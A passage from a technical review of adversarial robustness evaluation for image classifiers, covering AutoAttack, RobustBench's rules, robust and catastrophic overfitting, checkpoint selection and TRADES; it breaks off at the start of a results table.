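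Croce and Hein compared the targeted attack with an untargeted one with five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced robust accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.48 points. It ran nine searches instead of five, which may explain some of its advantage. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was often slightly better.

### FAB and Square Attack

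PGD searches for the highest loss within the limit ε. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches instead for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, as though the network were linear near the current image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to such a boundary is

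$$d = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t) \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the gradient entries. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100, so the estimated distance stays the same. This helps to explain why FAB handled the network of Atzmon and colleagues so well, leaving it at 40.73%.

The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory on a dataset with 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses the targeted version, which works on one decision boundary at a time, and limits it to nine target classes.

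Unlike FAB, Square Attack needs no gradients. It alters the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, queries the network, and keeps the change if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the others. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. On networks with good gradients, Square Attack usually finds fewer adversarial examples than 100 steps of Auto-PGD, but it can still find them when a network's gradients are uninformative. It was also the strongest of the four attacks on most of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested.

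### Taking the worst case for each image

Four networks from Croce and Hein's tests show when it matters that AutoAttack combines its attacks image by image. The figures are robust accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 0.031 for the last network and 8/255 for the others:

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
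| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Targeted APGD-DLR was the strongest single attack on the network of Rice and colleagues, a typical adversarially trained network. The network from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang and colleagues, 2020) looked almost invulnerable to attacks using the cross-entropy loss but had no robustness. FAB and Square Attack both did badly against the network from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan and colleagues, 2020).

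Xiao and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), keep only the k largest values in a layer and set the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the network's output jump, and the gradient gives little information about where those jumps are. Against this defence, FAB fails on every image and Square Attack does best.

Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable attack in the suite. Its score was at most 12 points above the best attack's on any network, while every other attack scored at least 58 points above the best on at least one network.

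RobustBench runs the attacks in the order of the columns, each only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on. On the network of Rice and colleagues, APGD-CE would attack at most the 8,534 test images that the network classifies correctly, targeted APGD-DLR would attack at most the 5,700 that remain, and FAB at most 5,343. That makes about 10.8 million gradient steps, compared with 19 million if every attack ran on all 10,000 images.

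The running time still varies considerably, because robust images must go through all four attacks. *RobustBench* reports that, on one Tesla V100 graphics processor, the evaluation took 1.6 hours for an ImageNet network with a robust accuracy of 25.31% and 15.1 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 78.80%. Because the attacks use random starting points and squares, the paper also repeats the evaluation of four networks with four random seeds. The standard deviation of the robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points, far below the sampling error.

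### Why more steps do not replace variety

A developer might hope to get the same result by running PGD for longer. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tested this on a defence of their own, a small network of the common ResNet-18 design trained on CIFAR-10. All the attacks had a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy |
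|---|---|---|
| PGD-1000, one run | 1,000 | 56.15% |
| PGD-50 with 1,000 restarts | 50,000 | 55.37% |
| GAMA-PGD, one run of 100 steps | 100 | 51.40% |
| AutoAttack | up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 50.88% |

PGD with 1,000 restarts used at least 26 times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack, but still overstated robust accuracy by 4.5 points compared with AutoAttack. Addepalli and colleagues report that the score levelled off as they added restarts, so another thousand would probably have changed little. Every restart maximised the same cross-entropy loss, and following that loss evidently doesn't lead to the perturbations PGD missed.

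A single 100-step run of GAMA-PGD, a gradient attack with a different loss, came within 0.52 points of AutoAttack, so on this network most of the improvement came from replacing the loss rather than combining four attacks. Running the full suite guards against cases like those of Pang, Chan and Xiao, where an evaluator can't know in advance which attack will fail.

Adding similar attacks to AutoAttack does not necessarily lower the measured robust accuracy much. When Addepalli and colleagues added another multi-targeted gradient attack and tested four larger networks, robust accuracy fell by only 0.01 or 0.02 points.

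### The version for randomised models

Some defences add random noise to the image or choose at random between several networks, so the same image may receive different labels on different runs. The gradient also varies between runs, and an attack that follows a single random gradient wastes many steps. Against these defences, Croce and Hein compute the gradient 20 times at the same point and step in the average direction, a technique called expectation over transformation. They run both forms of Auto-PGD once, without targets, which takes 4,000 gradient computations per image.

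Square Attack likewise accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes, and stops after 1,000 iterations to limit computation. Croce and Hein leave out FAB because it returns images on or very near the boundary between two classes, where a slight random change in the model can restore the correct label. Cross-entropy worked best on these models, perhaps because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has flipped, which makes the error more likely to recur on the next run.

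Croce and Hein evaluated nine randomised models and found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for each, by more than 10 points in seven cases. For one version of ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it, they measured 26.3% instead of the reported 52.8%. The true figures may be lower still, because Square Attack, the suite's black-box attack, may not reliably find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks miss in these models. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles, for instance when the networks in the ensemble mask their gradients.

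AutoAttack's software notes also list a separate version for the ℓ1 norm, released in March 2021. It limits the total size of the changes to an image.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to models from many research groups under fixed conditions. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench limits perturbations to 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. The maintainers test every ImageNet model on the same 5,000 randomly chosen images because attacking all 50,000 images in the usual test set would take too long.

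To join the leaderboard, developers need a public paper describing their method and must send the maintainers the trained model, though they don't have to publish the model. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. If developers have run AutoAttack but haven't sent the model, the maintainers may list it temporarily, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later. They also mark models trained on extra data, which tends to raise both clean and robust accuracy.

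The maintainers exclude three kinds of model because they know of no standard attack that evaluates them reliably. One kind has gradients that are zero almost everywhere, for example because the defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, while a slightly larger one changes it abruptly. An attacker can get round this by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, but has to find a suitable function for each defence. The maintainers also knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone.

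RobustBench excludes randomised models, even though AutoAttack has a version for them. The noise in these models weakens both white-box and black-box attacks, and averaging gradients over several runs often helps but is not always enough. Robust accuracy also means something different when a model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

The remaining exclusion covers models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Defense-GAN, for instance, searches a generative network's outputs for the image closest to the input, then classifies that image. A gradient attack has to compute gradients through every step of the search, which takes a lot of computation or fails altogether. Evaluators usually attack such defences with a combination of losses designed by hand.

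*RobustBench* argues that defences of these kinds often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. The description accompanying the RobustBench software makes an exception for those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing. This method takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and a clear enough majority proves that no small perturbation can change the result. The paper concedes that its rules could discourage research on the excluded designs, and promises to lift them if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, a model may be absent from the leaderboard because of its design rather than a lack of robustness.

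### Warnings and outside evaluations

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all these rules. The network of Xiao and colleagues, which has discontinuous outputs, prompted the first safeguard against this. Square Attack had lowered the network's robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The maintainers therefore ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the developers' figure of 52.4% was much too high, but its own figure was still more than twice the new one.

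AutoAttack's code now issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level left by the white-box attacks, which is more than 20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set. It also issues a warning when the model being tested breaks one of RobustBench's three restrictions. When the maintainers described the system in 2021, they had flagged only one leaderboard entry, the network of Xiao and colleagues, as potentially unreliable.

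The 0.2-point test can give false alarms. On the certified MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 0.91 points lower under Square Attack than under the strongest single white-box attack. This gap would probably trigger the warning, even though the certificate proves that AutoAttack's score is close to the true value. The test can also miss a problem, because if a defence stops all four attacks on the same images, Square Attack does not lower robust accuracy below the white-box result and no warning appears.

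RobustBench therefore also accepts attacks from outsiders, especially adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Anyone can submit a result through a form in the project's code repository. If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation in a separate column. Some developers have submitted such results for their own models, combining AutoAttack with another targeted attack that sometimes lowered the score slightly.

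These outside results provide some independence, since Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack and also helped create the leaderboard that uses it. The results also give developers less reason to build a defence that resists only AutoAttack's four attacks. The maintainers have said they will replace AutoAttack as the standard test if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beats it on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation.

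## Training experiments: using validation data to decide when to stop

RobustBench tests finished models, so developers need another score to decide which checkpoint to submit. In ordinary training, test performance tends to improve slowly until the end, so the last checkpoint is usually about the best and the choice hardly matters. Rice and colleagues showed that adversarial training doesn't follow this pattern. Their remedy, which later groups adopted, is to track robust accuracy on held-out images and keep the checkpoint where it peaks.

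### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues first repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues. They trained for 200 epochs with PGD-10 and measured robust error on the test images throughout. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop. With further training, it rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, 8.2 points above the minimum, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

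The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All figures are test errors in percent under ℓ∞ attacks, and "best" means the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error:

| Dataset and limit | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
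| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

Selection bias, at most a point or two here, explains little of these differences, since the smallest rise in the table is 6.6 points.

On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. A developer who watched only clean error would therefore have kept the last checkpoint, which was much less robust.

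The ImageNet result is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from a published model and continued training it. Its robust error fell from 66.4% to a best of 62.7%, then rose. The final robust error has a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so the network was getting worse in general, not only under attack.

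Because the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint came just after a drop in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the rate more gradually. The error curves became smoother, but robust overfitting remained, and the best checkpoint under each of these schedules was worse than the best under the stepwise schedule. On SVHN, where they started with a learning rate of 0.01, overfitting began before the first drop. Very wide networks had lower robust error than moderately wide ones, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training, but at every width the final error was higher than the best.

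Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images that the network was not trained on. In catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when developers train with FGSM, the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD even on the training images. A developer can therefore detect catastrophic overfitting by running PGD on a training batch.

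### The comparison with TRADES

These results cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. One of the leading methods was TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. The TRADES paper had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training.

Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code until training converged. Robust test error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end, so the reported result depended on stopping early. The published code ends training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100-epoch schedule, the checkpoint just after that drop had the best test performance.

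Rice and colleagues then gave plain adversarial training the same advantage by choosing its checkpoint on the test set. With the same network design and PGD-20 attack, its robust error was 42.3%, so plain adversarial training with early stopping did at least as well as TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains from newer training methods.

A stronger attack changes the comparison somewhat. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust models and applied early stopping to all of them, using images from outside the test set. They found plain adversarial training and TRADES level under PGD-40 with the CW loss, but not under their final suite, which combines two forms of Auto-PGD with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class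 in turn:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD-40 | Final suite |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| TRADES | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| Difference | −0.02 points | 1.11 points |

The plain result under the suite is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so TRADES's lead of 1.11 points is unlikely to be luck. But the lead is small, and Gowal and colleagues nearly closed it by raising the perturbation limit in plain adversarial training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, which brought the result to 51.81%. Rice and colleagues were right that early stopping accounted for most of TRADES's apparent advantage, but the remaining point could not be seen in a comparison under PGD alone.

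### Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images

Rice and colleagues had chosen the checkpoints in these comparisons by looking at the test set, a practice they criticise. They therefore checked whether held-out data would work as well. They removed 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the removed images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint. The validation and test curves also followed each other closely throughout training.

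A validation set this small is enough, despite its sampling error, because robust overfitting raises the robust error by several points and keeps it high for many epochs. The validation set only has to show roughly when the rise begins. The result also suggests that using the test set to choose the stopping point had not distorted the earlier comparisons much, since it made a difference of only 0.2 points here.

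This is good evidence that held-out images can replace test images when the attack stays the same. But it comes from one network on one dataset, and Rice and colleagues used PGD both to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. They didn't test whether the checkpoint that does best under PGD-10 would also do best under a stronger suite. If every checkpoint had the same attack gap, PGD and the suite would rank them identically, but the gap may vary. Suppose checkpoint A scores 53% under PGD with a gap of five points, and checkpoint B scores 52% with a gap of three. A scores higher under PGD, but B scores higher under the suite, by 49% to 48%. Croce and Hein's tests give the suite score of only one finished network by Rice and colleagues, so they don't show how the gap changed during training.

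### Early stopping compared with other remedies

Early stopping discards the second half of a training run, so a method that prevented overfitting altogether might do better. Rice and colleagues tried several on the same ResNet-18. They added penalties on large weights (ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation), blanked out a random square in each training image (Cutout), and trained on blends of two images and their labels (MixUp). They also added 500,000 unlabelled images to which an ordinary classifier had assigned labels. For each method they searched for the best setting, and obtained these robust test errors:

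| Method | End of training | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| MixUp | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| 500,000 extra images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

None of the methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Combining them with early stopping lowered the error by at most 0.4 points, except for the extra images, which lowered it by 6.5 points.

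Like the two columns here, work on robust overfitting commonly reports the best and last checkpoints side by side. The difference shows how much a network deteriorated. But researchers usually pick the best checkpoint using the test set, as was done here, so the best column shows what a perfect choice of checkpoint would have achieved. Only the first row shows the result of a choice a developer could make without looking at the test images.

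In the last row, where training used 500,000 extra images, robust error no longer rose steadily late in training but fluctuated. Its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.3 points, so a developer who kept the last checkpoint might get a good network or a bad one. Choosing a checkpoint can therefore be worthwhile even without robust overfitting.

### Validation procedures in later work

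Gowal and colleagues made the hold-out experiment a routine part of training. They trained two networks for each setting and ran PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images throughout training. They kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy from each run, then chose the one of these two that did better on the same images. They tested only that network on the full test set with the final suite. On Rice and colleagues' network, this suite gave a robust accuracy of 53.38%, almost the same as AutoAttack's 53.42%.

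Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, followed the same procedure. So, with small changes, did Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, a comparison of training methods that try to move images further from the boundaries between classes. The table shows which images and attacks each group used to choose checkpoints:

| Work | Images for choosing | Attack for choosing | Final test |
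|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, main comparisons | The test set | PGD-10 or PGD-20 | The same attack and images |
| Rice and colleagues, hold-out experiment | 1,000 held-out images | PGD-10 | PGD-10 on the test set |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1,024 held-out images | PGD-40 | Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted on the test set |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1,024 held-out images | PGD-40 | Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted on the test set |
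| Brooks and colleagues | 1,024 of 5,000 held-out images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |

A validation set of this size is better suited to choosing checkpoints than to choosing between two runs. In the ten baseline runs of Gowal and colleagues, final robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so two runs typically differ by about 0.3 points. If two runs give different results on a tenth of the 1,024 images, the standard error of the measured difference is about one point. Choosing the run with the higher validation score is then only slightly more reliable than tossing a coin, although it does no harm.

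Researchers who choose a checkpoint using held-out images may still use the test set for other decisions. Gowal and colleagues compared training losses, network sizes and other settings by their robust accuracy on the test set, then combined the best-performing choices in their final models. This could have tuned the recipe slightly to the CIFAR-10 test images. As a partial check, they applied the same settings to CIFAR-100 without further tuning, and robust accuracy was 8.46 points above the previous best result. Having looked at the CIFAR-10 test set can't explain an improvement of that size.

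The planned length of training still matters with early stopping. Gowal and colleagues always kept the checkpoint that performed best on the validation images. Without extra data, robust accuracy was 50.80% for runs of 200 epochs and 50.16% for runs of 400. With 500,000 extra images, it was highest at 400 epochs (58.41%) and fell to 56.98% at 800. A longer schedule also lowers the learning rate later, so its best checkpoint isn't simply the one a shorter run would have produced.

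### Weight averaging

An early-stopped network depends on catching a brief peak, and a developer who saves checkpoints too rarely may miss it. Weight averaging makes the peak wider. The developer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here θ is the current set of weights and τ is a number slightly below 1. The developer uses the averaged copy for validation and as the finished model, but it plays no part in training. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra data and 0.73 points with it. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, which made the exact stopping point less important.

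However, averaging only delays robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999, so their average mostly reflects the last 1,000 steps, which is about ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with their batches of 512 images. Once the network has been overfitting for longer than that, the good weights from before contribute almost nothing to the average. Consistent with this, they found that the averaged network's robust accuracy also declined after the learning rate dropped.

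They reasoned that averaging should help most when all the networks being averaged are good, so they looked for ways to keep them good. CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with a patch from another, prevented robust overfitting in their experiments. When they combined it with averaging, the resulting network's robust accuracy rose until the end of training. Under the final suite, this network was 3.06 points more accurate than one trained with averaging and ordinary random cropping.

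This result qualifies the finding of Rice and colleagues that data augmentation adds little to early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues agree that, without averaging, CutMix and Cutout have roughly the same peak accuracy as ordinary cropping. CutMix helps only when there are many good checkpoints to average, so a developer who judged it by its best single checkpoint would miss the benefit.

### Training on large synthetic datasets

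Extra data reduces robust overfitting more directly. Rebuffi and colleagues report that the overfitting disappeared when they added the 500,000 images that Rice and colleagues had used. These images came from a large collection of photographs outside CIFAR-10, and such a collection isn't always available. A preprint by Rebuffi's group, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), showed that images from generative models could be used instead, and reported a robust accuracy of 64.20% without external data.

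In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures step by step, to generate up to 50 million images in the style of CIFAR-10. Their ablation experiments, in which they varied one factor at a time, included early stopping. They conclude that the generated data "eliminates robust overfitting".

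Their training settings may explain this. For a dataset of 20 million generated images, each epoch of 50,000 images consisted of 10,000 real and 40,000 generated ones. Over 2,400 epochs, the network therefore trained on each generated image about five times on average. Rice and colleagues trained their networks on every image 200 times. A network has far less opportunity to memorise images that it trains on so rarely. The network still trained on each real image about 480 times, but real images made up only a fifth of each epoch.

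Synthetic data remains the main remedy for robust overfitting in 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the method of Wang and colleagues as arguably the most effective treatment so far. Its comparison on CIFAR-10 includes runs of 200 epochs without synthetic images and up to 2,400 epochs with them. It also includes IKL, a training loss that the paper groups with methods aimed at robust overfitting. IKL raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.88 points without synthetic data, but by only 0.44 points with 20 million synthetic images. The smaller gain is consistent with the synthetic data having already removed most of the overfitting, though the two comparisons used networks of different depths.

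Huang and colleagues' figures don't isolate the effect of early stopping, because the longer runs also had more data. To measure that effect, a developer would have to run AutoAttack on both the best validation checkpoint and the last checkpoint of the same run. The difference should be small if robust overfitting has gone and weight averaging has smoothed out the fluctuations. Tracking a validation score would still be a safeguard that adds little compute, since the developer can't know in advance that a new dataset is large enough. For example, the 500,000 images that removed overfitting for Rebuffi and colleagues did not stop accuracy from falling in Gowal and colleagues' 800-epoch runs.

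### Choosing with a stronger attack

Gowal and colleagues recommend using strong attacks on the validation set as well as the test set. They do so because a large network trained with MART, a method that gives misclassified images more weight, had a robust accuracy of 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their final suite. An early-stopping rule based on PGD-20 would have used a score more than ten points too high.

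Their own choice, PGD-40, takes twice as many steps, but Addepalli and colleagues' experiment suggests that more steps can't replace a different kind of attack.

Brooks and colleagues picked checkpoints with PGD-20. To choose hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, they selected two networks from each set they had trained: the one with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest robust accuracy under APGD-CE, the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack. They then ran all of AutoAttack on both. They write that they selected these networks on validation images, but the caption of their results table refers to the test set, so it isn't clear which they used.

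For a method called DyART, which concentrates on images that lie close to a class boundary, the choice of criterion made an enormous difference. For a simpler method with an exponential loss, it made almost none:

| Method | Criterion | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | Clean accuracy | 84.89% | 18.77% | 0.01% |
| DyART | APGD-CE | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |
| Exponential loss | Clean accuracy | 87.51% | 47.38% | 0% |
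| Exponential loss | APGD-CE | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |

Selecting by APGD-CE restored DyART's robustness but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 points. But a developer who used the same score to choose between the two methods would have picked the exponential loss, which has practically no robustness. APGD-CE still relies on cross-entropy, and the exponential loss probably produces networks on which cross-entropy gives misleading gradients. These experiments also don't show how much APGD-CE improves on PGD-20 as a criterion, because Brooks and colleagues compared APGD-CE only with clean accuracy.

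The extra computation a stronger attack needs depends on how often the developer runs it. Running PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images after each epoch adds about 8% to the gradient steps that PGD-10 training uses for attacks, and 100 steps of APGD-CE would add 21%. AutoAttack takes too much computation to run after every epoch, but a developer could use PGD to shortlist five checkpoints and run AutoAttack only on those. With 1,000 validation images, this would take at most 9.5 million gradient steps and 25 million queries, compared with 98 million gradient steps for the attacks in a 200-epoch training run. The benefit of using a stronger attack is harder to predict because it depends on how much the attack gap varies between the checkpoints of a single run.

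## Training experiments: when the validation score misleads

Early stopping can pick one of the worst checkpoints if the validation attack becomes less effective during training. This failure is easy to detect when a network learns to resist a single-step attack, but much harder when PGD-10 itself stops working.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM needs one gradient per image for the attack instead of ten. Researchers long dismissed it because the resulting networks had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that the outcome depends on where the attack starts and how far it steps. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and attacked them with PGD-50 and ten restarts. The figures are accuracies in percent:

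| Training attack | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93 | 40.38 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The best FGSM run took 12 minutes and the PGD-7 run 69.

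The two networks with 0.00% had been fairly robust earlier in training, as their early-stopped versions show. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting, and it takes only an epoch or two. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a network that had collapsed this way. It correctly classified 78.0% of clean images, 73.0% of those attacked with FGSM, and none of those attacked with PGD or AutoAttack.

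A developer who tests on held-out images will still miss the problem if the attack is FGSM. In an experiment from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around epoch 13, and FGSM accuracy jumped on both the training and test images because the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the images.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the failed attacks were too uniform. An FGSM step of 8/255 from the original image moves each colour value by exactly 8 levels, or not at all if its gradient is zero. A step of 16/255 from a random start also ends at the limit, because the projection cuts off any excess. The network can therefore learn to resist perturbations of exactly 8 levels while staying vulnerable to smaller ones. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations contained more intermediate values than the perturbations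 found for a robust network.

The shape of the loss helps explain this. FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope and takes one large step up it. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the loss of a network with masked gradients curves sharply close to the image, so this approximation fails. Gomes followed the gradient away from individual images and found that the loss rose steeply at first and then quickly fell. FGSM steps over the peak, while an attack that takes smaller steps can stop near it or change direction.

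Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.82 to 0.00. From then on the training attack had almost no effect, so the network was effectively training on clean images.

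FGSM training can nevertheless produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with FGSM from random starts and checked it with an exact verifier. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, its certified accuracy was 96.8% and its accuracy under PGD was 97.53%.

### Catching the collapse with PGD

To catch the collapse, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. The check takes 640 gradient steps, about 1% of the number FGSM training uses for its attacks in an epoch. Stopping early rescued both failed runs in the table, but their robust accuracy was still about six or seven points below that of the best FGSM run.

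The attack used for validation needs enough steps to detect a loss of robustness. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. A developer who used the three-step attack to choose a checkpoint would have kept one that was no longer robust to the ten-step attack.

Training with random starts still needs a check. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that random starts only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, well beyond the 30 epochs for which Wong and colleagues had trained. Larger perturbations are also harder to handle. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), FGSM training with random starts and early stopping reached 22.24% at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10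 training. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that even N-FGSM, a variant that adds stronger noise, collapses at larger limits.

Some developers repair the network instead of stopping. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes switching to PGD training whenever a collapse appears. Pan resets the weights to their running average if validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, and it fell at least 9.6 points at the start of every observed collapse. In one run, the 8-point threshold led to a final robust accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack, while a 10-point threshold delayed the reset by an epoch and led to 7.94%.

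All these remedies depend on the PGD attack still working, but Li and colleagues found runs in which PGD-10 failed to show the loss of robustness.

### The TRADES loss

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied the training method that early stopping had brought level with plain adversarial training. TRADES minimises the following loss:

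$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attacked image's probabilities differ from the clean image's:

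$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x+\delta)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical. With two classes, a shift from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50% gives a divergence of 0.37. β sets the weight of this term, so a larger β puts more emphasis on stable outputs and less on clean accuracy.

Plain adversarial training uses the correct label both to attack the image and to update the weights. The TRADES attack ignores the label and looks for the perturbation that changes the output most. The weight update then reduces that change, which is the second term of the TRADES loss. A network can achieve a low second term by giving stable outputs throughout the permitted region, or by making the attack miss the perturbations that change its output. Researchers had already abandoned a similar approach, logit pairing, because it could mask gradients.

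### Two runs with different seeds

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the training attack took ten steps of 2/255. After each epoch they ran PGD-10 on validation images. They kept the checkpoint with the highest score and tested it with AutoAttack.

In their appendix, they refer only to "the validation set" and don't specify which images it contained. According to a figure caption, each training epoch used 50,000 images, which is the whole CIFAR-100 training set, so they apparently held none out. The validation images may have been the test images. If so, the selection used test data, but the difference between the two scores would come entirely from the difference in attacks.

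Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these accuracies in percent:

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
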